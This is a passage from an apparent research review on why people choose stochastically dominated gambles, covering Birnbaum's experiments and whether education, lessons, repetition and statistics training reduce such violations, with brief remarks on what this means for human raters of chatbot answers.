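The rates of 60% and 70% are a poor guide to how often people violate dominance in general, because Birnbaum built these pairs to produce violations. When he generated three-branch gambles at random, one gamble dominated the other in a third of the pairs, but his model predicted a violation in fewer than 2 cases in 10,000. It also predicts no violation for some pairs similar to the original. If G+ pays $2, $40 or $96 and G− pays $2, $50 or $96, with the same chances as before, the model predicts that people will choose G+.

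The model also leaves some violations unexplained. In Birnbaum's 2023 experiment, 220 people faced each problem four times, and some of the problems made dominance as plain as possible. Both gambles depended on the same draw of a red, white or blue marble, and one paid at least as much for every colour. People still chose the worse gamble in 4% to 18% of cases. Almost all of these violations came from people who generally preferred safe gambles, and they occurred when the worse gamble had the narrower range of prizes. These people's violation rate on such problems was 28% to 45% after correcting for slips.

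Birnbaum suggests that people who chose the dominated gamble were looking for the safe option and not comparing the prizes. In an earlier study of 22 people, two chose the dominated gamble 60 times out of 60, though they were almost perfectly consistent and transitive in 720 other choices.

### Are the violations just a failure to notice?

Levy (2008) disagrees with Birnbaum in *First degree stochastic dominance violations*. He found no significant violations of dominance in his experiments, and the violations that did occur became rarer as the dominance became easier to see. He attributes them to bounded rationality, the limits on people's attention and ability to calculate, and argues that they are no reason to reject expected utility theory or cumulative prospect theory.

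The split form supports part of this, since lining up the branches removes most violations. But if people were only failing to notice which gamble was better, they should choose the worse one about half the time, and in Birnbaum's experiments they chose it significantly more often. Different gambles could explain the different results, because Birnbaum's model predicts violations for few pairs.

The violations in another of Birnbaum's displays are also hard to explain as a failure to notice dominance. This display stated the chance of winning each amount or more, so people could read off the figures in the first table above without adding anything. The violation rate was 83%, compared with 62% in a control group. Using the true-and-error model, Birnbaum estimated that 92% of the people who saw this display really preferred the dominated gambles, compared with 72% of the control group.

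People may have misread the new figures as ordinary branches. They would then see a 95% chance of $14 in G+ and a 90% chance of $90 in G−, which would make G− look obviously better. If so, giving people the correct information is not enough to help them see dominance.

The two accounts overlap, since a person who gives too much weight to a small prize because it appears on two lines is also showing bounded rationality. The remaining dispute is whether such errors are predictable enough to need a new theory. For pairs built by Birnbaum's method, the evidence favours him, because he predicted the direction of the error in advance and found it in all 12 conditions.

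### Dividing money along a budget line

Economists also test dominance by asking participants to divide a budget between two assets, rather than choose between two ready-made gambles. Each asset pays only if a particular event happens. The possible divisions appear as a line on a computer screen, and the participant clicks a point on it.

Williams (2023) works out when such a choice is dominated in *Violations of first-order stochastic dominance*. Suppose X and Y are equally likely, the asset that pays in X costs 0.4 per unit, the asset that pays in Y costs 0.6, and the budget is 12. A person who buys 7.5 units of the first asset and 15 of the second spends the whole budget. Swapping the quantities would give her the same chances of the same payoffs for 10.5, and she could spend the remaining 1.5 on more of either asset.

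If one asset is at least as likely to pay as the other and no more expensive, and is either likelier to pay or cheaper, then buying less of it than of the other violates stochastic dominance. If the likelier asset is also more expensive, no choice on the budget line is dominated, and any division could reflect someone's attitude to risk.

Williams applied the rule to 140 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who had completed several tasks that economists use to measure attitudes to risk. In some tasks, students used sliders to buy the assets with cash from a jar. In the price list task, they made six choices in a row between a safer and a riskier lottery as the terms gradually changed. A consistent person switches between the lotteries at most once, so Williams counted a list as a violation if the student switched back.

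| Task | Violations | Rate | Rate with random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget line | 263 of 1,960 | 13% | 39% |
| Sliders, could keep cash | 131 of 1,278 | 10% | 39% |
| Sliders, had to spend all the cash | 135 of 1,247 | 11% | 39% |
| Price list in text | 23 of 280 | 8% | 90% |
| Price list drawn as dots on budget lines | 21 of 140 | 15% | 90% |

The violation rates are similar, at 8% on the price list and 13% on the budget line, but the price-list result is better. Someone answering a price list at random would almost always produce a violation, so the rate there is much further from chance.

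Most of the violations were also tiny. Williams classed only about 1% of choices on the budget lines and sliders as major violations, and 77% of students made none. On a budget line, many students seem to have aimed for equal amounts of both assets, which guarantees the same payoff whatever happens, and clicked slightly to the wrong side.

A comparison with simulated students, whose attitudes to risk varied randomly from one choice to the next, supports this. On budget lines, the simulated students made 141 violations on average, 50 of them major. The real students made 263, 17 of them major. Randomly varying attitudes to risk would therefore have produced fewer but larger errors than the students made.

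### Ordering, monotonicity and independence

Since the 1950s, most criticism of expected utility theory has concerned a different principle, independence, which says that someone who prefers A to B should still prefer A after both are mixed with the same chance of some third prize. The economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953 that people often violate this principle. Most later theories, including cumulative prospect theory, relaxed it while keeping transitivity and dominance.

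In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) tested all of these principles together. They gave 168 students at Berkeley and UCLA 50 budgets each to divide among three assets. Only one asset would pay, and each was equally likely to be the one. The researchers inferred the students' preferences from their choices. If a student picks division A when she could have afforded B, and on another budget picks B when she could have had A with money to spare, no stable ranking can explain both choices.

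To measure how serious such contradictions are, the researchers calculated how much the budgets would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear. A score of 0.95 means that a 5% reduction is enough, which they interpret as wasting up to 5% of the money.

Each student received three scores, for increasingly strict requirements. The first requires only that some stable ranking in which more money is better could explain the choices. The second also requires the ranking to respect stochastic dominance, and the third requires it to follow expected utility theory, including independence. On the first score, 63% of students scored above 0.95, compared with 28% on the second and 16% on the third.

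The average score was 0.875 on the second requirement and 0.852 on the third. The average student therefore fell 0.125 short of perfect consistency with a ranking that respects dominance, and requiring independence as well lowered the score by only another 0.023. The first gap was larger than the second for 85% of students. Results were similar for 956 people who divided money between two equally likely assets. Dembo and colleagues conclude that theories relaxing only independence can explain little of what people get wrong.

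The comparison may make independence look slightly better than it is, because any careless click that creates a contradiction or a dominated choice adds to the first gap. None of the 168 students had a perfect score on dominance, but violations were easy to commit. When assets are equally likely, buying even slightly less of a cheaper one is a violation, and each student had 50 chances to do so. The budgets were drawn at random, so the experiment did not repeat questions in a way that would separate slips from preferences.

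But the small second gap does not seem to come from a weak test. The researchers simulated students who chose at random but had the same dominance scores as real students. Among those who scored above 0.95 on dominance, the first gap was larger than the second for 66% of real students but only 4% of simulated ones. Real students followed expected utility theory more closely than their dominance scores alone would predict.

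Intransitive preferences explain little here too. Of the 168 students, 141 contradicted themselves at least once, and all 141 did so directly between two budgets. A person with stable but intransitive preferences would contradict herself only in longer cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

Birnbaum's explanation does not cover these violations either. The task shows three equally likely outcomes in the same way, with no merged branches, and the TAX model satisfies dominance under those conditions. Dembo and colleagues suggest that people may use rules of thumb that leave them considering only part of the budget, or that their preferences may depend on a reference point, such as the risk-free division, that moves when the prices change.

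## Whether more educated people violate dominance less

Birnbaum's first participants were undergraduates, so critics could fairly ask whether people who had finished their education would choose the same way. In 1998 he put a 20-question version of his experiment on the web, partly to test experts on decision making.

### Birnbaum's web studies

Birnbaum recruited sample A by emailing every subscriber to the mailing lists of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making and the Society for Mathematical Psychology. Subscribers passed the link on to friends, who passed it on again. Most members of the two societies are professors and graduate students, who know the standard human errors and have a professional interest in avoiding them. He recruited sample B mainly through websites that list contests with prizes. The comparison group was the 124 undergraduates who made all 20 choices twice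 in a computer lab.

Everyone faced two problems on which his theory predicts violations. One was the original pair, G+ and G−. In the other, the better gamble offered a 94% chance of $99 and otherwise paid $8 or $6. The dominated gamble offered a 91% chance of $99 and a 3% chance of $96, and otherwise paid $6.

| | Sample A | Sample B | Students in the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,224 | 737 | 124 |
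| College graduates | 60% | 47% | 0% |
| Doctorates | 11% | 3% | 0% |
| Had read scientific work on decision making | 31% | 19% | 13% |
| Women | 56% | 61% | 73% |
| Average violation rate | 52% | 59% | 68% |

The violation rate falls as the share of graduates rises, but education explains only part of the difference. People in sample A who had no degree violated dominance in about 58% of choices, still 10 points below the students' rate. So most of the 17-point gap between the students and sample A must have another cause. The higher share of women among the students accounts for only about half a point of that gap. Birnbaum suggests that his web participants may have been brighter, or better taught, than lab students with the same age and years of education.

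Comparing people within each sample avoids this problem. The next table gives violation rates by sex and education, with the number of people in brackets.

| Education | Women, sample A | Women, sample B | Men, sample A | Men, sample B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No degree | 60% (318) | 66% (248) | 53% (163) | 56% (141) |
| Bachelor's degree | 62% (206) | 57% (148) | 43% (195) | 56% (98) |
| Some postgraduate study | 45% (108) | 59% (41) | 36% (88) | 56% (32) |
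| Doctorate | 42% (54) | 55% (11) | 38% (80) | 57% (14) |

In sample A, the violation rate for women fell from 60% without a degree to 42% with a doctorate, and the rate for men fell from 53% to 38%. Women with a bachelor's degree did no better than women without one, and only those with postgraduate study had a lower rate. Among men, most of the decline was between those without a degree and those with a bachelor's degree.

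In sample B, men stayed near 56% at every education level. Women with a bachelor's degree did better than women without one, but education beyond a bachelor's made no clear difference.

Sample B included only 25 people with doctorates, so it provides little evidence about them. The figure for the 11 women comes from 22 choices, and one different answer would move it by almost five points. But small groups cannot explain all the differences between the two samples. Among the nearly 300 men with a bachelor's degree and no further study, 43% of choices violated dominance in sample A and 56% in sample B, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

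### The experts

Birnbaum notes that people in sample A were more often educated in decision making, which might be why their education was more strongly related to their choices. He could look at experts directly because 95 people in sample A had a doctorate and had read scientific work on decision making. Most of them belonged to the Society for Judgment and Decision Making.

These experts violated dominance in 42% of choices overall and in 50% of choices on the original pair. They do not seem to have been guessing, because when the same pair appeared in its split form, with the branches lined up, 46 switched from the dominated gamble to the better one and only 7 switched the other way.

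Some participants with doctorates wrote to Birnbaum that they had chosen the gamble with the higher average payoff, and one said anyone who did otherwise would have to be insane. This rule would have prevented every violation, because a dominated gamble always has the lower average payoff, but nobody in sample A followed it on all 20 choices.

In sample A as a whole, people who had read about decision making made slightly better choices. On the original pair, 53% of them chose the dominated gamble, compared with 60% of those who had not, but the readers were probably also more educated. Among people with doctorates, the difference runs the other way. The 134 of them together violated dominance in 39% of choices, which implies a rate of about 33% for the 39 who were not in the expert group, compared with 42% for those who were. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance, but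 it does not suggest that knowing the research helped.

Later summaries can make the relationship with education look simpler than it was. For example, *Allais for the Poor* (Herrmann, Hübler and colleagues, 2016) gives Birnbaum's violation rates as 70% for undergraduates and 50% for people with doctorates. The 50% matches the experts' rate on one of the two problems, but their average was 42%. Readers could also infer from the two figures that violations fell steadily with each level of education, which did not happen among the men in sample B. The abstract of Birnbaum's original report on sample A, *Testing Critical Properties of Decision Making on the Internet* (1999), is more careful. It says that violations became less common with education but remained substantial among people with doctorates who had read about decision making.

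### Why correlation is weak evidence here

The highly educated people in sample A were unusual. Many were invited because they belonged to a society for the study of judgment, and professors who enjoy probability puzzles were presumably more likely to volunteer than those who don't. Sample B drew a different kind of graduate from prize-contest sites, and in that sample the relationship between education and dominance violations was weaker for women and absent for men.

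Birnbaum also points out that educated people tend to be more intelligent and wealthier, and he measured neither. Intelligence might lead people both to stay in education and to notice dominance, in which case the degree would have no effect of its own. He says researchers would have to randomly assign people to different kinds of education to find out.

Theory also gives a reason to expect that education might make little difference on these gambles. Herrmann and colleagues analyse them with prospective reference theory, which assumes that people don't fully trust the probabilities they read, so they mix these with a starting assumption that every listed prize is equally likely. If all three prizes in each gamble were equally likely, G− would pay $66 on average and G+ about $40.70. With the stated chances, G+ pays 40 cents more on average. Because the first difference is so much larger,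 a person who values money at face value will prefer G− even if she gives the starting assumption a weight of just 2%.

According to this theory, education could greatly reduce a person's distrust of probabilities without changing her choices. For example, if education cut the weight from 30% to 5%, she would still choose the dominated gamble. The theory is only one account of the violations, but if it is right, people's understanding could improve without the violation rate falling.

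Education is also associated with fewer violations of independence, the principle that Allais had questioned. Herrmann and colleagues tested 778 people in rural north-eastern Thailand, where adults average four to six years of schooling. About 54% violated independence, and the more educated did so less often. The researchers cite a study by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller that found the same pattern in about 1,500 Dutch people. Neither sample came from a professional society, so the relationship between education and consistency is not just a product of Birnbaum's mailing list. Intelligence and wealth could still explain it.

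### Education and choices along a budget line

Another Dutch study, *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013), tested how consistently people choose along a budget line. The 1,182 adult participants were drawn at random from the CentERpanel, an online survey panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. They divided points between two accounts on 25 budget lines, and the computer then paid out one of the two accounts, each with a 50% chance.

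Choi and colleagues scored each person with the same measure as Dembo and colleagues. The average score was 0.881, which means that budgets had to shrink by an average of about 12% to remove all contradictions from a person's choices. Students and staff in an earlier experiment at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they made twice as many choices and so had more chances to contradict themselves.

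This score does not detect every violation of dominance. Someone who always puts all her points in the first account never contradicts herself, so she scores a perfect 1. But whenever the first account is more expensive, she gets fewer points than the second would have given her for the same 50% chance. In the panel, 29 people behaved almost exactly like this.

To catch such cases, Choi and colleagues calculated a second score. They copied each person's 25 choices, swapped the two accounts in the copy, and tested all 50 choices together. The accounts are equally likely to pay, so swapping them should make no difference to the person choosing. If someone buys more of the expensive account, that choice contradicts its swapped copy. The average on this stricter score was 0.733.

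The researchers then compared people with different levels of education, adjusting for sex, age, income, occupation and household composition. The table shows how much higher each group scored than people with only primary or lower secondary education.

| Education | Consistency | Consistency and dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Upper secondary or senior vocational | +0.009 | +0.021 |
| Vocational college or university | +0.026 | +0.060 |

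Only the figures in the bottom row differ clearly from zero. Their standard errors are 0.011 and 0.018 respectively, so the relationship is somewhat clearer when the score includes dominance. Age had a larger association with the scores than education did. People aged 50 to 64 scored 0.052 lower than those under 35 on the first measure and 0.077 lower on the second.

Self-selection is less of a worry here than in Birnbaum's studies. Of the invited panel members, 968 never logged in and 190 started but gave up. Choi and colleagues knew these people's age, education and income, and used a standard statistical method to correct for how they differed from those who finished. The correction left the results almost unchanged. They could not test the method's assumption that people's record of answering other surveys is unrelated to how consistently they choose.

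Intelligence remains a possible explanation. For 467 participants, the researchers also had scores on the cognitive reflection test, which has three short questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents, but many people say 10. The correlation between test scores and consistency was 0.19. That is weak, but three questions measure ability only roughly, so the true relationship is probably stronger.

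Education predicted consistency poorly in this panel, which limits its use to a developer selecting consistent raters, whether or not education causes consistency. The gap of 0.026 between the highest and lowest education groups is about a fifth of a standard deviation. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the highest group would be more consistent than one from the lowest about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. All the characteristics the researchers included, from age to number of children, together explained 7% of the variation.

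Consistency on one task also only weakly predicts consistency on another. Of the 1,182 participants, 624 had taken part in a different gambling experiment in the same panel that estimated how often each person chose at random. The correlation between the two measures of consistency was only 0.18. Both tasks involved money and risk, so they could be even worse at predicting how consistently a rater compares chatbot answers.

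### A reanalysis of three samples

Two American studies later used the same task, so researchers could check whether education mattered elsewhere. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, reanalysed the Dutch data together with samples of 1,119 and 1,423 people from American survey panels. They used a different measure, which was how much prices would have to change for a person's choices to fit expected utility theory exactly, assuming the person dislikes risk. The choices of people who often picked dominated options tended to be further from the theory.

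Highly educated people were closer to expected utility theory than the least educated in the Dutch sample (p = 0.002), but the difference was not statistically significant in either American sample (p = 0.155 and p = 0.295). Age was a more reliable predictor, with the youngest group closer to the theory than the oldest in all three samples.

Education may still matter in the United States. The difference was in the same direction in every sample, and the American comparisons involved so few people that a difference as large as the Dutch one could easily have gone undetected. The degrees of freedom that Echenique and colleagues report imply that the smaller of the two education groups had at most 122 people in one American sample and 48 in the other. This was probably the least educated group, since the researchers used the Dutch categories and few American adults leave school that early.

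### A year of school fees in Malawi

Two studies have tried to measure the effect of schooling itself, and they reached opposite conclusions. In *The role of education interventions in improving economic rationality* (2018), Kim, Choi and colleagues studied girls at secondary schools in Malawi, where primary school is free but secondary school is not. They offered girls in randomly chosen classrooms a year's tuition and a monthly cash allowance, provided they stayed in school. The support was worth about $70 per student, according to *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

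Four years later, the researchers followed up 2,812 girls who had been in ninth or tenth grade when the programme began. The girls divided money along budget lines in two tasks, one involving risk and one in which they could wait for a larger payment.

Among girls who had been in ninth grade, those who received the offer scored 3.3 percentage points higher for consistency on the task involving risk, and 3.1 points higher on the task involving time, than those who had not. The offer had no effect on girls who had been in tenth grade.

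The programme had also helped the ninth graders' schooling more than the tenth graders'. The ninth graders had just reached the point when school fees begin and many girls leave. The offer made them 8.3 percentage points less likely to drop out and 14.1 points more likely to pass the national exam at the end of tenth grade. *Can Financial Education Support Increase Economic Rationality?*, a conference abstract on the same trial, reports that the offer raised the tenth graders' pass rate by only 4.6 points.

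The difference between the grades is some evidence that the money alone didn't make the girls more consistent. If it had, for instance by relieving financial worry, the tenth graders should have improved too. But the difference could be partly luck, because researchers who divide a sample into groups are more likely to find an effect in one of them by chance. The effect appeared in both tasks, but that is only mildly reassuring because the same girls did both.

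It is less clear what about schooling produced the improvement. J-PAL reports that the programme did not change total years of schooling for the two grades combined. The exam results cannot easily account for the gain either. The offer changed the result for about 14 in 100 ninth graders. If only those girls became more consistent, each would have had to gain about 23 points to raise the average by 3.3. The average score without the offer was roughly 83 out of 100, so most girls had too little room to gain that much. The benefit presumably reached many girls who would have stayed in school and passed anyway, perhaps because they missed fewer lessons.

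Changes in cognitive ability, personality and attitudes to risk and waiting explained about a third of the improvement. The rest could come from something else schools teach, or from imprecise measurement of these traits.

Kim and colleagues describe the result as a gain in economic rationality, but they tested only whether the girls' choices were consistent with some stable ranking of the options. The trial doesn't show whether the girls would also violate dominance less.

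### An extra year of compulsory school in England

*Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality* (Banks, Carvalho and Perez-Arce, 2019) uses a 1972 change in English law that raised the minimum school-leaving age from 15 to 16 for pupils born after 1 September 1957. People born shortly before and after that date should be alike in most other respects, so comparing them is almost as good as an experiment.

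The researchers surveyed 2,700 people born within three years of the cutoff and had each make 25 risky choices for real money. The reform had increased education, qualifications and income, but the researchers found no effect on people's decisions or the quality of those decisions.

This is good evidence against a large effect, but a modest one could have gone undetected. The law made no difference to pupils who would have stayed until 16 anyway. IZA World of Labor's *How effective is compulsory schooling as a policy instrument?* reports that close to 25% of pupils had been leaving at 15. If the extra year raised these pupils' consistency by 3 points, about as much as in Malawi, the average for everyone born after the cutoff would rise by only about 0.75 points.

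A sample of 2,700 people is too small to detect such a change reliably. In the Dutch panel, consistency scores had a standard deviation of about 13 points. If the English scores varied as much, the difference between two groups of 1,350 people would have a standard error of about half a point, and adjusting for the age difference between the groups would increase it. The researchers would miss an effect of 0.75 points more often than not. But if the extra year had raised affected pupils' scores by 10 points, the average would have risen by 2.5 points, and the researchers would probably have noticed.

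The two studies may therefore not conflict, since a small benefit from schooling would be consistent with both. Different circumstances could also have produced a real difference in results. The Malawian girls received money and chose to stay in school, while the English pupils were required to stay. Kim and colleagues tested the girls four years after the programme, when any benefit was still recent. The English participants had left school decades before they were tested, and work and experience may have evened out any difference the extra year had made.

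Both studies concern secondary school. In Birnbaum's sample A, men with a bachelor's degree and women with postgraduate education had the lower violation rates, but no one has randomly assigned people to either level of education. NVIDIA's vendors required raters to have a relevant degree for science questions, and neither study measured how that level of education affects consistency.

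## Whether training and professional experience reduce the violations

Researchers can randomly assign people to a short lesson more easily than to a university degree. Birnbaum had speculated that training might reduce violations of stochastic dominance, though he thought it might take a graduate-level course. Some of his collaborators expected that showing people how to split the branches would make a large difference. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues, who trace this disagreement to a conversation in 2010, tested such a lesson in two experiments. One of these supplied the earlier estimate of how often people slip.

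### A lesson in splitting branches

People rarely choose the dominated lottery when the display splits the branches so that they line up. If they could learn to split the branches themselves, they should also avoid that lottery when the display doesn't split them.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,309 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They analysed data from 1,072 after removing duplicate internet addresses and the fastest and slowest responses. One group saw only the split form of the lotteries. The other two groups chose between the lotteries in their original merged form, took the lesson, and then chose again.

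The lesson showed both lotteries as rows of tickets. Participants switched between the merged and split views at least six times, while vertical lines appeared and faded to mark where the branches divided. The instructions were to compare the lotteries ticket by ticket and work out which one always paid at least as much as the other.

Before the lesson, 68% of one group and 71% of the other chose the dominated lottery, compared with 18% of the people who saw the split form. The lesson cut the combined rate from 70% to 59%. After it, 166 people moved from the dominated lottery to the better one, and 92 moved the other way. The lesson probably didn't confuse those 92 people, who were 13% of the trained participants, because 11% of an untrained group in the second experiment made the same switch.

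One group practised on the same pair it faced before and after the lesson, and its violation rate fell from 68% to 55%. The other group practised on a similar pair, with prizes of £98, £92, £8 and £4, and then saw the original pair for the first time. Its violation rate on that pair was 63%, 5 points lower than the rate for untrained people, and chance could easily produce a gap that small. The collaborators had agreed that they would be impressed if the lesson brought the rate on a new pair significantly below 50%.

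Participants also made a choice during the lesson, when they could see both views, and only 33% picked the dominated lottery. But the improvement often disappeared once they could no longer see the split view. Of the 302 people who picked the dominated lottery before the lesson but not during it, 177 chose a dominated lottery again afterwards. The rate was 51% among those who faced the same pair again and 67% among those who faced a new one.

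### Five explanations for the small effect

The second experiment tested five explanations for these results. The researchers recruited 1,998 people through Prolific, a similar website, and randomly assigned them to five groups. The table shows how often each group chose the dominated lottery from the original pair.

| Group | People | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson, only a 20-second wait | 402 | 65% | 66% |
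| Lesson | 402 | 70% | 59% |
| Lesson, plus a question about which lottery was likelier to pay better | 395 | 77% | 61% |
| Lesson, the same question, and the option to say "indifferent" | 401 | 74% | 53% |
| Lesson before any choice | 398 | – | 56% |

The untrained group did not improve by answering again, so repetition alone does not explain the improvement after the lesson. The group's rate rose slightly, from 65.4% to 66.2%, and was still 66% when the same pair appeared a third time. The difference between this group's change and the second group's puts the effect of the lesson at 11.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 17.9.

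The lesson might instead have lowered the violation rate by confusing people, so that they slipped more often. To check this, the researchers repeated the choices and applied the true-and-error model. They estimated that 63% of the trained group really preferred the dominated lottery in the original pair, compared with 72% of the untrained group. On a second pair, not covered in the lesson, the estimates were 59% and 74%. Slip rates were between 12% and 16% throughout, so the lesson seems to have changed some people's preferences.

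In this experiment, unlike the first, the lesson worked at least as well on a new pair of lotteries as on the original pair. But among people who would otherwise have preferred the dominated lottery, it changed the preferences of only about one in eight for the original pair and one in five for the new pair.

A third explanation, that people knew the other lottery was likelier to pay better but rejected it for some other reason, fits few of those who chose the dominated lottery. When the researchers asked the third group which lottery was "more likely to yield a better outcome", 294 of the 305 people who had chosen the dominated lottery mistakenly named that one. After the lesson, 86 of the 294 changed both their belief and their choice. Only 10 changed their belief and still chose the dominated lottery.

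Some participants may have misunderstood the question, however. The researchers also asked it about a pair in which one lottery paid slightly more on 16 of its 20 tickets, while the other had a higher average because its four best tickets paid £98. Only 51% correctly said the first lottery was more likely to pay better, and only 39% did after the lesson. Some people may have named the lottery they thought was better overall, or repeated their choice. The figure of 294 may therefore overstate how many people compared the chances incorrectly. There is still very little sign that people knowingly chose the worse lottery.

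The fourth explanation was that people had no preference and the experiment forced them to choose. In the group that could say they were indifferent, very few people did, and most still chose the dominated lottery before the lesson. After the lesson, the share choosing it fell by 20 percentage points in that group and by 16 in the group without the option, but the difference was not statistically significant.

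The same group also compared the better lottery with a split version of it. Both versions offer the same chances of the same prizes, but before the lesson 214 of the 401 people preferred the split version and 55 preferred the merged one. The lesson taught that they are equivalent, yet 180 people still preferred the split version afterwards. Birnbaum's TAX model predicts this preference because splitting the £96 branch in two gives the large prize more weight.

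Finally, people might have stuck with their first answer to avoid contradicting themselves. The group that took the lesson before making any choice had a violation rate 3.7 points lower than the group that chose both before and after it. The confidence interval runs from 10.5 points lower to 3.2 points higher, so sticking with a first answer could explain part of the lesson's weak effect, but probably not most of it.

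A longer or more demanding lesson might have worked better. People who switched between the two views more often were less likely to choose the dominated lottery afterwards, by 1.8 percentage points per extra switch in the first experiment and 0.8 in the second. Perhaps more careful people both switched more and learned more, but those who switched more in the second experiment had not done better before the lesson, which is some evidence against this explanation. If the switching itself helped, ten extra switches would reduce choices of the dominated lottery by only about 8 points, based on the second experiment.

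Participants also had little financial reason to concentrate, since only one of them would win a prize. In Birnbaum's earlier work, though, a better chance of playing for real money made no difference.

### Changing the display

In the first experiment, the split display reduced violations far more than the lesson did. The violation rate was 50 percentage points lower among people who saw the lotteries already split, and had no lesson, than among those who saw the original pair. The lesson reduced the rate by 11 points.

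After the lesson, people still have to remember that branches can be split, recognise a problem where splitting helps, work out the split and then trust it over their first impression. The split display removes the first three steps. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues compare their result with research on the bat-and-ball problem, in which people often keep giving the intuitive wrong answer even after someone has pointed out the mistake.

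Redesigning the display doesn't reliably reduce violations either, since one of Birnbaum's displays made them more common. The tickets of two lotteries are also easier to line up than the contents of two chatbot answers. A form that made raters compare the answers one claim at a time might reduce violations, but the lottery experiments don't test this.

### Repetition without feedback

The untrained group did not improve when it saw the same pair three times. Repetition can help with other kinds of choice, according to *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024). The study had 308 participants, most of them students, at the University of St Andrews and the University of Bonn. Each person faced 15 menus of two to four lotteries, and saw every menu five times without learning the result of any choice. The computer then selected one of the 75 choices to count for real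 money. People could also postpone a choice, which cost them 50 pence or cents if the computer selected that menu.

The table gives the share of people who broke each principle at least once in their first and last rounds of 15 menus.

| Principle | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Removing an option that was not chosen should not change the choice | 62% | 33% |
| Transitivity | 25% | 12% |
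| Independence | 32% | 25% |
| Stochastic dominance | 7% | 3% |

The share of people whose 15 choices all fitted one strict ranking of the lotteries rose from 34% to 57%. The change for independence was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The table's rows can't be compared with each other, because people had more chances to break some principles than others. For example, only one pair of menus tested independence, while five sets of three lotteries tested transitivity.

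The dominance problems were much easier than Birnbaum's. In one of them, both lotteries had a 30% chance of paying £20 and otherwise paid £10 or nothing, but the chance of nothing was 10% in one and 20% in the other. The fall from 7% to 3% therefore doesn't suggest that repetition would eliminate the violations on Birnbaum's pairs.

Dohmen and Gerasimou think people were discovering or constructing their preferences as they went along. At the end, they showed participants the pairs on which their first and last choices differed, without saying which choice had come first, and asked which lottery they now preferred. Participants named their later choice 71% of the time and their earlier one about 26%. Participants' average decision time had also fallen from 20.7 to 8.1 seconds.

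Another possibility is that people settled on a shortcut. Someone who always took the lottery with the smallest chance of paying nothing would have a definite answer on 13 of the 15 menus. She would never contradict herself on those 13 or violate dominance, and she could decide quickly. If people did this, the rise in consistency would not show that they had thought more carefully about what they wanted. Raters comparing chatbot answers could also become more consistent by adopting a shortcut, such as always preferring the longer response.

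Dohmen and Gerasimou tested participants' reasoning with 16 questions, including verbal problems and number sequences. People who scored higher were more consistent, but the correlation was only 0.12, even weaker than the one Choi and colleagues found with their three-question test. Of the people whose choices did not fit a single ranking at the start, those who became consistent by the last round had answered 63% of the questions correctly, compared with 58% for those who did not, a difference of less than one question. Dohmen and Gerasimou describe this analysis as exploratory. They compared several groups on many combinations of questions, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

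The 81 students of economics or business did not differ significantly in consistency from everyone else. In an analysis adjusted for test scores, sex and level of study, they were more consistent than humanities students, but so were students of mathematics, computer science, psychology and law. Students choose their subjects, so these comparisons don't show that studying a subject made anyone more consistent.

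The option to postpone may also have helped. A later version of the paper, *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025), cites three studies in which people chose more consistently when they could avoid choosing. Forcing a choice doesn't seem to explain violations of dominance, but it could make preference labels inconsistent in other ways when raters can't record a tie.

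### Courses in statistics

Much longer training has improved how people reason, though the studies tested a different skill. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught people the law of large numbers, the principle that larger random samples tend to resemble the whole population more closely. In one of their test problems, Keith plays two slot machines for a few minutes and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. A good answer includes the fact that Keith has seen very few plays.

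They began with a 25-minute session for adults and high-school students in New Jersey. Some of the 347 participants read an explanation of the rule and watched an experimenter draw samples of coloured gumballs from an urn. Others read three worked examples, and a third group did both. The table shows how often each group used statistical ideas in its written answers.

| Training | Answers that used statistical ideas |
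|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| One-sentence statement of the rule | 44% |
| Explanation and demonstration | 56% |
| Worked examples | 54% |
| Both | 64% |

Among answers that mentioned a statistical idea, the share that applied it correctly also rose, from 54% without training to 71% with both kinds. On three of the seven problems that could reveal overuse of the rule, trained people were more likely than untrained people to complain wrongly that a sample was too small (about 16% versus 10%).

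The examples were all about measurable things such as sports results, but people improved just as much on problems about personal impressions. In a second experiment, with 166 undergraduates, the kind of example people had studied also made little difference. However, people took both tests immediately after training, while the rule was still fresh in their minds.

The full session's 22-point gain is about twice the gain from the lesson on dominance, but the two measures are quite different. Fong and colleagues scored whether people used statistical ideas in an explanation. The people learning about dominance had to choose the better lottery even though the other looked more attractive.

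To see whether students use statistical training outside the classroom, Fong and colleagues telephoned 193 men taking an introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan. They called a random half in the first week of term and the other half in the last week, and presented the call as a survey of opinions on sport. One question asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A good statistical answer is that the award goes to a player who has had an exceptional year, and his next year will probably be more ordinary. At the start of term, 16% gave a statistical answer, compared with 37% at the end.

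The share of statistical answers to a question about batting averages rose from 50% to 70%, but the statistics course made no difference on two other questions. Everyone in the comparison had enrolled in the course, so differences between people who choose to study statistics and those who don't cannot explain the gains. However, the students could have learned something elsewhere that term that improved their answers.

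Fong and colleagues also compared people with different amounts of training. They described a traveller who has a superb first meal at a restaurant and finds later meals disappointing, and asked participants why this keeps happening. About 5% of college students who had not studied statistics gave a statistical explanation, compared with 80% of research-laboratory staff, nearly all of them scientists with doctorates. The researchers note that the scientists presumably also had greater intellectual ability, and had learned about research methods outside their statistics courses.

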